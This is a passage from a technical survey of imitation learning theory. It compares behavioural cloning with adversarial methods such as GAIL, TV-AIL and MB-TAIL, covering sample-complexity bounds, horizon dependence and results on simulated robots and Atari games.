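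The expert in this example sometimes goes to the state that gives no reward, which an optimal expert would not do. If the learner can assume that the expert is optimal for the true reward, one method reduces the gap on this problem to order $H/N$, up to logarithmic factors. Rajaraman and colleagues could not extend this result to problems in general, and left open whether a gap of order $|S|H/N$ is always achievable. Without knowledge of the dynamics, assuming an optimal expert does not improve the worst case.

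### An interactive expert and a linear expert

An interactive expert provides information that a simulator cannot. In *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) proved the bound of order $\mu|S|H/N$ for a learner with such an expert, and showed that the offline gap can be of order $|S|H^2/N$ even when $\mu$ is 1.

The proof of the offline result adds a way out of the dead end, but only one of at least $H$ possible actions leads back, and an offline learner will probably fail to find it. A learner that knew the dynamics could find it by checking where each action leads, so on this problem a simulator would do as well as an interactive expert.

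The same paper extends its analysis from tables of states to a setting where each state-action pair has $d$ known features and the expert takes the action with the highest weighted sum of features. BC's gap is then at most of order $dH^2/N$, ignoring logarithms. If the weights are the same at every step (parameter sharing), one form of supervised learning achieves $dH/N$.

To use MIMIC-MD here, the learner has to know where its clone is certain to be right. Each recorded action rules out some weights, and a state counts as covered if all the remaining weights lead to the same action. For two actions and features spread evenly over a sphere, the uncovered states have a total probability of about $d^{3/2}/N$. If the reward is also linear in the features, the imitation gap comes to at most about

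$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac dN\cdot\frac{d^{3/2}}{N}}=\frac{H^{3/2}d^{5/4}}{N}.$$

Rajaraman and colleagues conjecture that the bound for MIMIC-MD holds more widely. The bound improves on $dH^2/N$ when the horizon is long compared with $\sqrt d$. It is worse than the $dH/N$ that supervised learning achieves with parameter sharing, though this comparison is a little unfair because the analysis of MIMIC-MD did not assume parameter sharing. In these bounds, knowing the dynamics gives a clear advantage only over a learner that has to learn a separate rule for every step.

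### Replay estimation

The original form of MIMIC-MD is unusable on a robot, because demonstrations cover practically no state in a continuous space. Swamy and colleagues replaced yes-or-no coverage with a weight between 0 and 1 for how far the clone can be trusted in each state. Their method, replay estimation, runs the clone in a simulator many times and weights each step by the product of the trust weights so far, so a rollout counts for less and less once it has passed through states where the clone is less trusted. It adds the real demonstrations, weighted by one minus the same product. An ordinary adversarial method then trains a policy to match the combined estimate.

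The guarantee has a neat form. Write $G_{\mathrm{BC}}$ and $G_{\mathrm{match}}$ for the bounds on the gaps of BC and plain matching. Up to constants, the gap of replay estimation is at most

$$G_{\mathrm{match}}\sqrt{\frac{G_{\mathrm{BC}}}{H}}.$$

Once BC's bound is well below the maximum loss $H$, replay estimation has a better bound than plain matching. With the values in the table above for 100,000 demonstrations, its bound is $14\times\sqrt{200/1000}$, or about 6.3, the same as MIMIC-MD's. But the theorem holds only under strong conditions. Training must recover parameters close to the expert's, which is a stronger requirement than predicting its actions well, and only a few states can lie near the boundary between two actions.

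Swamy and colleagues trained several clones from different starting points and trusted them where they agreed. Their experiments used simulated robots with episodes of about 1000 steps, at most 20 demonstrations, and 100 rollouts of the clone. With 12 demonstrations on a nearly deterministic task, replay estimation came close to the expert's performance, while plain matching made hardly any progress. Replay estimation also did better on walking and hopping tasks with random noise at every step. In a separate test, a tiny disturbance to the robot's initial velocity was enough for both methods to beat BC.

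The lead over plain matching is larger than one would expect from the tabular theory with so few demonstrations. One possible reason is that a neural network generalises, so the clone can be reliable in many states absent from the demonstrations. Swamy and colleagues suggest that the random starting state creates enough variation for replay to smooth out. The baseline may also have been weak, since GAIL had done far better with only four demonstrations on locomotion tasks in another simulator. After first publishing the paper, Swamy and colleagues tuned the baseline further and fixed bugs in their own method, which narrowed the lead on the noisy tasks but did not remove it.

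### The price of learning the dynamics

A learner that isn't given the transition function has to learn it by acting. Demonstrations are a poor source because they show only where the expert's own actions lead. Xu, Li and colleagues (2023) calculate in *Provably Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with Unknown Transitions* that if Abbeel and Ng's method estimated the dynamics from demonstrations alone, the number of demonstrations it needed would include a term that grows with the eighth power of the horizon.

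MB-TAIL instead learns the dynamics by exploring. It first collects rollouts without using a reward, favouring state-action pairs it has seldom tried, until its model can predict the value of every policy under every bounded reward to within a small error. It then clones half of the demonstrations and runs the resulting policy in the real environment to estimate, by counting, the part of the expert's distribution that this half covers. It estimates the rest from the held-out half, as in MIMIC-MD. Finally, it trains a policy adversarially inside the learned model.

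Let $g$ be the acceptable imitation gap and $|A|$ the number of actions. The table gives the order of magnitude of the data each method needs, without constants or logarithms, along with the values for 20 states, two actions, 100 steps and a gap of half a point. OAL (online apprenticeship learning) is an earlier adversarial method that matches the plain frequencies while it explores.

| Method | Demonstrations | Rollouts | Demonstrations in the example | Rollouts in the example |
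|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | $H^2\lvert S\rvert/g$ | none | 400,000 | 0 |
| OAL | $H^2\lvert S\rvert/g^2$ | $H^4\lvert S\rvert^2\lvert A\rvert/g^2$ | 800,000 | 320 billion |
| MB-TAIL | $H^{3/2}\lvert S\rvert/g$ | $H^3\lvert S\rvert^2\lvert A\rvert/g^2$ | 40,000 | 3.2 billion |

MB-TAIL needs as few demonstrations as MIMIC-MD, up to logarithmic factors, without being given the dynamics. In the example, it needs 360,000 fewer demonstrations than BC but uses roughly 9000 rollouts for each demonstration saved. That trade could be good in a fast simulator but terrible on a real robot. Nearly all the rollouts are used for exploration, and only about 800,000 are used to run the cloned policy.

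These guarantees are for the worst case, and easier problems can need far less data. Xu and colleagues tested the methods on a small problem with a dead end, using 100 demonstrations and up to 2000 rollouts. MB-TAIL did better than OAL for the same number of rollouts, and better than the older methods of Abbeel and Ng and of Syed and Schapire once it had more than 500 rollouts. MB-TAIL also extends to large problems if someone can group states that behave alike, and the number of groups then replaces $|S|$. Guarantees for more general classes of models and rewards need different tools.

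### What carries over to GAIL

GAIL runs its policy in the environment, so it gets the basic benefit of access to the dynamics. If it had enough rollouts, its training found the best match, and its discriminator could tell all state-action pairs apart, plain matching's bound of $H\sqrt{|S|/N}$ would apply.

The faster $1/N$ rate does not carry over to GAIL. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues describe GAIL as the same kind of minimax problem as MIMIC-MD, but with the raw frequencies in place of the improved estimate. GAIL does not force the policy to copy the expert's recorded actions, and in the two-state problem above, matching the raw frequencies means overriding the recorded action. Replay estimation could fix this without new demonstrations, since it only changes the data that the discriminator compares with the learner's rollouts. MB-TAIL's guarantee on the number of rollouts does not apply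 to GAIL either, because GAIL has no exploration phase and mostly visits states that its current policy reaches.

For small data sets, the guarantee is the same with or without the estimator, so whatever let GAIL succeed with so few demonstrations must already be present in plain matching with practice.

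## How can a single demonstration be enough?

In a 2022 test by Xu and colleagues, TV-AIL learned from a single demonstration on a problem with 19 good states and one dead end. It scored 0.71 points below the expert, out of a possible 1000, although its estimate of the expert's state-action distribution had a total error of about 1895. Xu and colleagues explain that if every wrong action leads to a dead end, a learner that knows the dynamics can work out the right action even in states missing from the demonstration, because a wrong action would take it somewhere the expert never goes. Its imitation gap is then at most one point, however long the episode.

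### Problems in which every mistake is fatal

The explanation covers a class of problems with finitely many states, each of them good or bad, in which episodes start in a good state. Four conditions define the class:

- In a good state, the expert's action earns a reward of 1 and every other action earns 0.
- The expert's action leads to a good state, and each good state has a positive probability of coming next.
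- Any other action leads to a bad state.
- Bad states lead only to bad states and give no reward.

Xu and colleagues modelled this class on simulated robots that fall over and on Atari games that end when the player makes a mistake. The class also includes the dead-end problem that Rajaraman and colleagues used to show the limits of offline methods, so BC's worst-case gap is still of order $|S|H^2/N$. But the dynamics in this class contain a lot of information about which actions are wrong.

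### The two-step example, continued

The small example where BC had a gap of 0.5 shows how TV-AIL uses this information. Its two good states are A and B. Both recorded episodes start in A, so BC has to guess in B at the first step. The expert's action leads to A or B with equal probability, and one recorded episode stays in A while the other moves to B.

Let β be the probability that the learner takes the expert's action in B at the first step, and suppose it copies the expert everywhere else. TV-AIL adds up the absolute differences between the learner's state-action distribution and the recorded frequencies. At the first step, the recorded frequency of A is 1, but the learner starts there in only half of its episodes, so A adds 0.5. The learner starts the other half in B, which has a recorded frequency of 0, so B adds another 0.5 whichever action the learner takes there. The first-step differences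 therefore add up to 1 for every β.

At the second step, the learner is in each good state with probability $(1+\beta)/4$ and in the bad state with probability $(1-\beta)/2$. The recorded frequencies are ½, ½ and 0, so the mismatch is

$$2\left(\frac12-\frac{1+\beta}{4}\right)+\frac{1-\beta}{2}=1-\beta,$$

and the total over both steps is $2-\beta$.

| β | Mismatch, step 1 | Mismatch, step 2 | Total | Imitation gap |
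|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 (BC's guess) | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

TV-AIL therefore sets β to 1 and matches the expert, although the demonstrations don't show what the expert does in B at the first step. A mismatch of 1 remains because both recorded episodes happen to start in A. This mismatch is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which one TV-AIL chooses.

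### How later steps determine earlier actions

In this example, the recorded frequencies at the second step happen to be exactly right. But a single demonstration contains only one state per step, so a learner in another good state adds as much to the mismatch as a learner in a bad state. Xu and colleagues used backward induction, which starts near the end of the episode and works towards the beginning, to prove that TV-AIL still chooses correctly. At each step $h$, they assume that the learner already copies the expert at every later step. The learner's actions at step $h$ then affect the mismatch at that step and at all later ones.

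Take the mismatch at step $h$ first. Let $x$ be the probability that the learner is in a particular good state, $p$ the probability that it then takes the expert's action, and $f$ the recorded frequency of that state. The state contributes

$$|f-xp|+x(1-p).$$

As long as $xp$ is below $f$, this equals $f+x-2xp$ and falls as $p$ rises. Once $xp$ reaches $f$, it equals $x-f$ and no longer depends on $p$. So no choice of $p$ is better than always taking the expert's action. If the state is missing from the data, however, $f$ is 0, and step $h$ gives no reason to prefer any action.

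The learner gets its guidance from the later steps. Suppose it raises $p$, so that an extra probability δ stays among the good states instead of going to the bad ones. At every later step, the mismatch from bad states falls by δ. The extra probability spreads over the good states, where it adds at most δ to the mismatch, so the total never increases.

In fact it makes the total strictly better. The recorded frequencies of the good states add up to 1. If the learner ever slips, its probabilities for those states add up to less than 1, so it must visit at least one of them too rarely. Because each good state can follow any other, some of the extra probability goes to that state and reduces the mismatch there. Taking the expert's action every time is therefore the only best choice at step $h$. The same reasoning applies to step $h-1$, and so on back to the start.

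The problem with 19 good states shows how strong this guidance is. The expert is equally likely to be in any of them, and the learner has one demonstration. If the learner is still among the good states with probability $g$ at some step, the mismatch at that step is

$$\Big(1-\frac{g}{19}\Big)+\frac{18g}{19}+(1-g)=2-\frac{2g}{19}.$$

A learner that is always in the bad state has a mismatch of 2 per step, and a perfect one still has 1.89. The difference is small, but it recurs at every step after a slip, so slipping with probability 0.01 at step 100 of 1000 raises the total by about 0.95. The remaining 1.89 per step is the estimation error, which the standard analysis counts as a possible loss but which is here a constant that no policy can reduce.

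The last step is an exception because no later step can correct it. TV-AIL may take any action in states missing from the data at that step.

### A bound without the horizon

Errors can therefore occur only at the last step, where they cost at most one point. Xu and colleagues bound the expected imitation gap by

$$\min\left(1,\ 2\sqrt{\frac{|S|-1}{N}}\right).$$

The horizon $H$ does not appear in the bound. With 20 states, the bound is 1 for up to 76 demonstrations and shrinks after that. For the dead-end problem with 12 states and 1840 demonstrations, it is about 0.15 points. Any method that doesn't know the dynamics loses about 368 points out of 1000 on that problem, averaged over the possible experts.

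BC's bound shrinks faster as $N$ grows, but it becomes the smaller of the two only when $N$ exceeds about $|S|H^4$. With 20 states and 1000 steps, that is 20 trillion demonstrations. Either of two small changes removes this exception. The learner can use BC's policy at the last step and TV-AIL's at all the others, which gives a bound of order $\min(1,|S|/N)$. Or TV-AIL can match the distribution for one extra step after the episode ends, which makes it recover the expert's policy at all $H$ steps.

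### The 20-state experiments

The measured gaps closely match the theory. Each gap is an average over 20 runs on the problem with 19 good states, one bad state and two actions.

| Demonstrations | Horizon | BC | TV-AIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 98.9 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1000 | 998.9 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 2000 | 1998.9 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 1000 | 997.6 | 0.55 |

With one demonstration, BC has no data for its current state 18 times out of 19, and it then guesses wrong half the time. It therefore has a 47% chance of error at each step and earns about 1.1 points in the whole episode. Ten demonstrations raise this to about 2.4 points.

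Three other adversarial methods did about as well as TV-AIL, so the result does not depend on measuring the mismatch by total absolute difference. With one demonstration and 1000 steps, Abbeel and Ng's method had a gap of 0.58, Syed and Schapire's 0.81, and GAIL 0.95. GAIL's gap is almost exactly 18/19, the gap a learner would have if it took the wrong action in every missing state at the last step and made no other mistakes.

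The comparison disadvantages BC in one respect, because the clone learned a separate policy for each step. The expert's action in this problem is the same at every step, and a demonstration of 1000 steps visits each good state about 53 times. A clone with one table for all steps would almost certainly have learned the right action everywhere and lost less than TV-AIL did. The experiment shows that TV-AIL can fill in missing actions, but BC fails here only because it doesn't share parameters across steps. If the right action changed from step to step, sharing would not help BC, but TV-AIL's guarantee would still hold.

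### What the guarantee requires

The theorem assumes that the learner knows the transition function. Xu and colleagues expect similar results if the learner estimates its own state-action distribution accurately from rollouts. Their 2023 method for unknown transitions, MB-TAIL, lacks the one-point guarantee, but its bound covers all tabular problems, not just this class.

Training must also come very close to the best possible match. If the total mismatch over the episode is $\varepsilon$ above the minimum, the bound on the gap increases by about $8\varepsilon/c$. Here $c$ is the smallest probability, over all pairs of good states and all later steps, of being in the second state at that step after taking the expert's action in the first. With 19 good states, $c$ is at most 1/19, so the bound increases by at least about $152\varepsilon$.

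In the experiments, $\varepsilon/c$ was about 0.44 at 1000 steps, which gives a guarantee of roughly 4.5 points, up to a constant. This ratio also implies that $\varepsilon$ was at most 0.023, while the total mismatch was about 1895. Training had found a near-perfect solution, and Xu and colleagues leave open why gradient-based training does so well here. Adversarial training of neural networks on a robot is unlikely to be this precise.

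The theorem is also consistent with the cliff problem of Swamy and colleagues, in which reward matching can lose an amount proportional to the horizon. They allow a fixed average error per step, so the total error grows with the horizon. The one-point guarantee holds only when the total error stays close to its minimum.

The condition that each good state can follow any other is stronger than it may look. Suppose the good states form two groups, and the expert starts in either group with equal probability and never crosses to the other. A single demonstration shows only one group. A learner that starts in the other group never matches the demonstration, whether it stays among the good states or goes to a bad one. TV-AIL therefore does not favour the right action there and may lose nearly all the reward in half of its episodes.

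Suppose the expert can get from any good state to any other, but only after $k$ steps. The argument about extra probability still determines every action except those in the last $k$ steps, so the gap is at most $k$ points. In a problem where states mix slowly, the bound could rise from one point to 50, but it would still not grow with the horizon.

The condition that only one action is right matters less because, according to Xu and colleagues, the analysis extends to experts who choose at random among several good actions, as long as the reward depends only on the state.

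### Isolated states

Xu and colleagues also describe an opposite class, in which TV-AIL's loss does grow with the horizon. Every action leaves the learner in the same state, but only the expert's action earns a point. A mistake therefore has no effect on later states, so later mismatches contain no information about it, and the problem splits into $H$ separate one-step problems.

In such a problem, TV-AIL can make mistakes even in a state that the demonstrations cover. In the one-step example, a state with probability 0.5 has a recorded frequency of 0.4. If TV-AIL takes the expert's action there with probability $p$, the state contributes $|0.4-0.5p|+0.5(1-p)$ to the mismatch, which is 0.1 for every $p$ between 0.8 and 1. TV-AIL may therefore take the wrong action in that state up to 20% of the time, while BC makes no mistakes there. If mistakes were fatal, later steps would break this tie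 in favour of the expert's action.

In the worst of these tied solutions, the imitation gap equals half the estimation error. That error adds up over the steps, so the gap grows in proportion to the horizon. The experiments used 100 isolated states:

| Demonstrations | TV-AIL, 100 steps | TV-AIL, 1000 steps | TV-AIL, 2000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.5 | 495 | 990 |
| 100 | 18 | 180 | 360 |

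GAIL and the two older methods had nearly the same gaps. Xu and colleagues do not report BC's results, but these are easy to calculate. A BC policy that guesses in states missing from the demonstrations would lose 495 points over 1000 steps with one demonstration and about 183 with 100. Knowing the dynamics does not help in this class, and TV-AIL loses its advantage over BC.

### How well do robots and Atari games fit?

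Hopper resembles the first class in that a fall ends the episode and the expert almost never falls. Xu and colleagues built their Hopper version of TV-AIL on DAC, which represents the end of an episode as a separate state. The discriminator could therefore recognise a fall as absent from the demonstrations, as the theory requires. TV-AIL's gap on Hopper stayed close to zero as the horizon grew, in line with the theorem.

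But a wrong torque rarely makes the hopper fall. The expert in these tests scored 3202 points over 1000 steps, and the clone trained on one demonstration scored about 660, as much as the expert earns in roughly 200 steps. The clone's torques can rarely have matched the expert's exactly, so most of its deviations must have been survivable. In the 20-state problem, by contrast, the clone earned about one point before it made a mistake.

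Avoiding falls also isn't enough to hop well. When Kostrikov and colleagues trained a learner on a constant reward for staying up, it reached only about a third of the expert's score. The robot can avoid the bad state by standing still, whereas in the first class every action except the expert's leads to it. The theory could explain how AIL learns from one demonstration not to fall, but the other two thirds of the score need another explanation.

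Hopper's physics is deterministic, and a robot in mid-air cannot reach an arbitrary pose in one step, so the condition on good states fails if read literally. It may hold loosely over several hops, since robots that start slightly differently soon pass through similar poses. This helps only if the discriminator treats similar poses as the same state. Xu and colleagues argue that generalisation by neural networks is not essential, because TV-AIL succeeds with tables. On Hopper, however, the learner practically never visits a recorded state exactly, so generalisation must explain part of its success.

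HalfCheetah is harder to reconcile with the theory, because its episodes never end early. GAIL still matched the expert there with four thinned demonstrations. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) reports similar results for a newer method. On a scale where 100 is roughly expert level, the method scored 90 on HalfCheetah with a single demonstration and 94 with the complete data set of a million transitions. Its average across Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2D and Ant was 99.1 with one demonstration and 99.7 with the complete data set. Learning from one demonstration therefore doesn't require a state with no way out.

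On Reacher, by contrast, GAIL did worse than random actions when it had four demonstrations. The simulated arm in this task can recover from a wrong movement, so this is the result one would expect if AIL's success depended on mistakes being fatal. But Reacher also has shorter episodes than the locomotion tasks, so the result is only weak evidence for that explanation.

The fit with Atari games depends on the game. Xu and colleagues cite Pong and Breakout as games in which a wrong action ends play. But in Pong, a missed ball gives the opponent a point and the game continues, and Breakout allows several misses. In both, many movements also make no difference while the ball is far away. Games with a single life and constant danger would fit much better.

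Even where mistakes are fatal, the learner has to be able to tell a bad ending from a good one. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) tested this on small grid worlds in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*. In one, the learner has to cross a room without touching lava, and the episode ends when it touches the lava or reaches the goal. DAC settled on poor policies in such tasks, even with 1000 demonstrations of about ten steps each. Jena and colleagues attribute this to the final state that DAC adds, which is the same for every kind of ending. The expert also reaches that state when it succeeds, so a learner that touches lava can seem to match the expert. A reward that can be negative as well as positive, without the added final state, worked better.

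### Later work

Several later papers drop some of these assumptions, but none seems to keep the guarantee of one point from one demonstration. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) still describes a 2022 horizon-free analysis, apparently this one, as limited to problems where a learner can reach the expert's states only by passing through all the earlier ones.

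MB-AIL, the model-based method from the test with 64 demonstrations, has a horizon-free guarantee that does not require tables or known transitions. Papers with such guarantees usually scale the total reward of an episode to at most 1. If Li and colleagues do too, they use "horizon-free" in a different sense from Xu and colleagues. It then means that longer episodes do not require more demonstrations to keep the loss below a given share of the total reward, though the loss in points can still grow in proportion to the horizon.

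The newest result is in *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), which adds penalties to both the learned reward and the policy, and proves an error bound of order $1/K+1/N$ for $K$ rollouts and $N$ demonstrations. The bound covers general function classes and experts who vary their actions. However, it applies to an imitation gap that includes the penalties, and it guarantees little when $N$ is 1 unless the constants are small. There still seems to be no theorem that explains success from one demonstration on HalfCheetah, where states are continuous and the learner can survive mistakes.

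## Does behavioural cloning with the log loss already close the gap?

BC's quadratic bound describes the worst case, and Foster and colleagues argue that BC as people actually use it can do much better. They analyse BC with the log loss, which is the ordinary form that maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations. Suppose that the expert is deterministic and that the learner's policy class Π contains the expert's policy. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the imitation gap is at most

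$$8B\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{N},$$

where $B$ is the largest total reward possible in one episode and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class.

The horizon $H$ does not appear in this formula. If every step can earn a point, $B$ equals $H$ and the gap grows linearly with $H$, as it does in the bounds for AIL. If the total reward is at most 1, for example a single point for reaching a goal, longer episodes do not widen the gap. On this account, AIL has no general advantage over BC in how its errors grow with the horizon.

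### Counting episodes instead of steps

Let $q$ be the probability that an episode contains at least one disagreement between the learner and the expert. The learner and the expert receive the same reward in an episode without disagreement, and in any other episode the learner receives at most $B$ less than the expert. The gap is therefore at most $Bq$.

It makes no difference to $q$ which of the two is acting. Suppose the expert acts, and at each step we also draw the action that the learner would have taken. The probability that they agree throughout is

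$$\sum_{s_1,\dots,s_H}P(s_1)\prod_{h=1}^{H-1}P_h\big(s_{h+1}\mid s_h,\pi^E_h(s_h)\big)\prod_{h=1}^{H}\pi_h\big(\pi^E_h(s_h)\mid s_h\big).$$

If the learner acts and we check its actions against the expert's, we get exactly the same sum, because the two go through the same states for as long as they agree. Per-step error rates, however, depend on who is acting. A clone can be wrong 0.1% of the time in the expert's states and 37% of the time in its own. The older analysis introduces a factor of $H$ when it moves from one set of states to the other, and counting whole episodes avoids that factor.

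It remains to estimate $q$ from the demonstrations, which is easiest if every policy in Π is deterministic. A policy that disagrees with the expert in a share $q$ of episodes matches all $N$ demonstrations with probability $(1-q)^N$, which is at most $e^{-qN}$. The chance that any policy this bad matches them all is at most $|\Pi|e^{-qN}$. Setting this equal to δ gives

$$q\le\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}.$$

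With 1000 candidate policies, 100 demonstrations and 95% confidence, a clone that fits the data disagrees with the expert in at most 9.9% of episodes, whether an episode has 50 steps or 5000. For classes that include stochastic policies, Foster and colleagues replace this disagreement rate with the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how much two probability distributions over whole episodes differ. Minimising the log loss keeps the squared distance small, and $q$ is at most four times as large.

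The older bound of $H^2\varepsilon$ is still correct for a given error rate ε, but it becomes too loose when combined with the worst-case estimate of ε. In the worst case for learning, a few episodes are wrong at every step, so ε is as large as $q$. Performance suffers most for a given ε when each bad episode contains one fatal mistake at the start, but then ε is only $q/H$. The loss is at most $Hq$ in both cases. Substituting ε = $q$ into the older bound gives $H^2q$, but no clone can be in both situations at once.

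BC with a loss that counts wrong actions achieves the same rate if it fits the demonstrations perfectly and every candidate policy is deterministic. The log loss has a better guarantee when training stops short of the optimum. A remaining error of ε in the training objective adds a term of order $B\varepsilon$ to the gap with the log loss, compared with $BH\varepsilon$ when counting wrong actions. Part of this difference comes from the units, because Foster and colleagues measure the log-loss error per episode and the wrong-action error per step.

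### One policy for all steps

The horizon can still enter through the size of the policy class. For tabular problems with $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, the bounds are as follows, without constants:

| Policy class | $\log\lvert\Pi\rvert$ | Gap, one point per step | Gap, total reward at most 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One table for all steps | $\lvert S\rvert\log\lvert A\rvert$ | $H\lvert S\rvert\log\lvert A\rvert/N$ | $\lvert S\rvert\log\lvert A\rvert/N$ |
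| A separate table for each step | $H\lvert S\rvert\log\lvert A\rvert$ | $H^2\lvert S\rvert\log\lvert A\rvert/N$ | $H\lvert S\rvert\log\lvert A\rvert/N$ |

The second row reproduces the quadratic growth that Rajaraman and colleagues proved unavoidable for offline learners, so the results do not conflict. Their hard problem requires the right action in a given state to change from step to step, which shared parameters mostly rule out. With 12 states and 1840 demonstrations, a clone with a separate table for each step loses about 368 points out of 1000 on that problem. If the expert's action in each state never changes and the clone uses one table for all steps, the counting argument limits $q$ to 0.6% at 95% confidence, so the clone loses at most about 6 points.

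Parameter sharing also removes the guaranteed benefit of an interactive expert. Foster and colleagues prove a bound for a log-loss version of DAgger that adds up the complexity of the policy class at each step and multiplies the sum by the recoverability μ. With separate policies, the bound is $\mu\log|\Pi|/N$, which is better than BC's whenever μ is smaller than $B$. With full sharing, the sum counts the same complexity $H$ times, so the bound becomes $\mu H\log|\Pi|/N$. For dense rewards, this is no better than BC's bound unless one mistake loses much less than a point.

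The theorem guarantees little for the very small data sets on which AIL's lead is most striking. Even with only two candidate policies, its bound exceeds the total reward, and so guarantees nothing, until there are about 35 demonstrations. The sharper counting argument reduces that number to four. But a neural network can represent far more than two policies. A network with two hidden layers of 64 units, suitable for Walker2d, has about 5700 weights. Even if each weight could take only two values, the counting argument would need almost 4000 demonstrations to guarantee anything. Finer measures of a network's complexity might reduce this number, but the theorem does not show that BC should succeed with one demonstration.

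### A lower bound for every method

Foster and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on linear growth in general. For any $N$ and $H$, there is a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies on which every learner has an expected gap of at least order $H/N$. This holds even if the learner knows the dynamics, can query an interactive expert, and loses at most one point per mistake.

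Such a loss can arise in a problem with isolated states, where every action leaves the learner in place. Suppose each episode starts in a rare state with probability $1/N$ and in a common state otherwise, and the two candidate policies differ only in the rare state. If none of the $N$ episodes starts in the rare state, the learner has to guess, and a wrong guess loses $H$ points whenever an episode starts there. The expected gap is about $0.18H/N$. An interactive expert does not help, because the learner cannot ask about a state that never comes up.

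A lower bound of this kind needs only one bad problem, so AIL can still do better on others. In the problems where every mistake leads to a dead end, the dynamics contain the missing information, and TV-AIL loses at most one point at any horizon. Xu and colleagues explain that this result does not contradict an earlier linear lower bound by Rajaraman and colleagues, because the problem used to prove that bound is outside the class Xu and colleagues study. The two-state problem here is also outside that class.

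An interactive expert can also help in special cases. Foster and colleagues add a state to their hard problem where the expert's answer would reveal which of the two policies it follows. The expert never visits this state, so adding it doesn't help BC. It doesn't help DAgger either, because nothing in the algorithm directs it there. A learner that deliberately visits the state and queries the expert can match the expert after a few episodes. AIL can't do this because it has no expert to query.

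BC's bound also shrinks faster with more data than many AIL bounds. Li and colleagues compare it with the bound for their own adversarial method, MB-AIL. With a deterministic expert, reducing the bound on the gap to a tenth takes ten times as many demonstrations for BC but a hundred times as many for MB-AIL. However, the two bounds start at different values, because BC's depends on the size of the policy class and MB-AIL's on the size of the reward class.

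### Experts who vary or make mistakes

If the expert chooses at random between actions, the guarantee weakens. Ignoring constants and the confidence level, the gap is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\log|\Pi|}{N}}+\frac{B\log N\,\log|\Pi|}{N}.$$

The quantity $\sigma^2$ measures how much the expert's random choices affect its own total reward. It is the variance in expected future reward that comes from the choice of action at each step, summed over the episode. It is zero for a deterministic expert and never exceeds $B^2$. With one point per step, the first term can therefore be as large as $H\sqrt{\log|\Pi|/N}$. In that case, keeping the loss below a fixed number of points takes a number of demonstrations proportional to $H^2$, even with shared parameters.

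Suppose the expert tosses a fair coin at the start of each episode. Heads leads to a state worth one point per step for 1000 steps, and tails leads to a state worth nothing. In 100 demonstrations, the frequency of heads typically differs from one half by about five percentage points. The average return of a clone that copies this frequency therefore differs from the expert's by about 50 points. This equals $\sigma/\sqrt N$, since the standard deviation σ of the expert's return is 500.

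Foster and colleagues prove a matching lower bound that holds with constant probability and also applies to interactive learners. Rajaraman and colleagues had found a faster rate for stochastic experts in tabular problems, but it applies to the average gap over all possible data sets. In the coin example, the lucky and unlucky data sets cancel out, so the average gap is zero even though a typical clone is 50 points off. The typical error matters more to anyone who trains a single clone on a single data set.

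Random choices with small consequences do much less harm. If no action changes the expected total by more than one point, $\sigma^2$ is at most $H$, and the typical error over 1000 steps with 100 demonstrations is on the order of 3 points instead of 50.

Mistakes in the demonstrations are more harmful. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) considers an expert who follows a good policy but takes a corrupted action with probability η at each step. The learner must recover the clean policy, and is given η and the corruption process. The natural version of log-loss BC still finds the clean policy with enough data, but its error bound contains a factor of about $(1-\eta)^{-H}$. With 1% corruption, this factor is 2.7 for 100 steps and more than 20,000 for 1000 steps. It can appear even when the clean policy is deterministic and in the learner's class, so the guarantee of Foster and colleagues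 also depends on clean demonstrations.

### Walker2d, BeamRider and Hopper

To test their prediction, Foster and colleagues varied the horizon between 50 and 500 steps on Walker2d and the Atari game BeamRider. The experts had learned by reinforcement learning and always took their preferred action. The clones had the same network architecture as the experts. Since the theory concerns a bounded total reward, the researchers rescaled the scores so that the expert averaged at most 1 at every horizon.

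On Walker2d, the clone's loss on this scale was roughly the same at all horizons. On BeamRider, it shrank slightly as episodes got longer. Foster and colleagues suspect this is because longer demonstrations contain more examples. Training with squared error instead of the log loss worked about as well on Walker2d, so the choice of loss does not explain the result there.

The horizon mattered in two further tasks, even with shared parameters. In one, a small language model had to close brackets in the right order, and its clone did clearly worse when there were more brackets. In the other, a car had to avoid obstacles on the way to a goal, and the clone did slightly worse on longer roads. The expert's network had larger weights at longer horizons, slightly larger for the car and much larger for the brackets. Foster and colleagues take this as a sign that the expert's policy had become more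 complex, which corresponds to a larger $\log|\Pi|$.

The Hopper results of Xu and colleagues look very different. BC's gap there grew much faster than the horizon, and rescaling does not remove the effect. As a share of the expert's score, the clone lost 1% at 100 steps, 37% at 500, 79% at 1000 and 96% at 2000. The two experiments differ in several other ways:

| | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|
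| Demonstrations | 1 at every horizon | several numbers, including 500 |
| Horizon | 100 to 2000 steps | 50 to 500 steps |
| Expert's training | 1 million steps | 500,000 steps |
| Clone's network | follows *Rethinking ValueDice* | same architecture as the expert's |

The number of demonstrations is probably the most important difference. With one demonstration, the bound is far above 100% of the reward, so it is consistent with losses of both 1% and 96%. If the clone has enough data to finish most episodes without falling, the share it loses can stay flat. On Hopper, ten demonstrations reduced the loss at 1000 steps from 79% to 44%, which is still much more than a clone that rarely falls would lose.

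The amount of data per demonstration matters too. In the 2020 experiments by Xu, Li and Yu, BC also did worse on Walker2d at longer effective horizons, but they changed only the discount factor and kept the same demonstrations. BC therefore had no extra examples to learn from at longer horizons, whereas in the tests by Foster and colleagues the demonstrations got longer with the horizon. A fair test of the theory on Hopper would use hundreds of full demonstrations at horizons of 1000 and 2000 steps.

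### When actions are continuous

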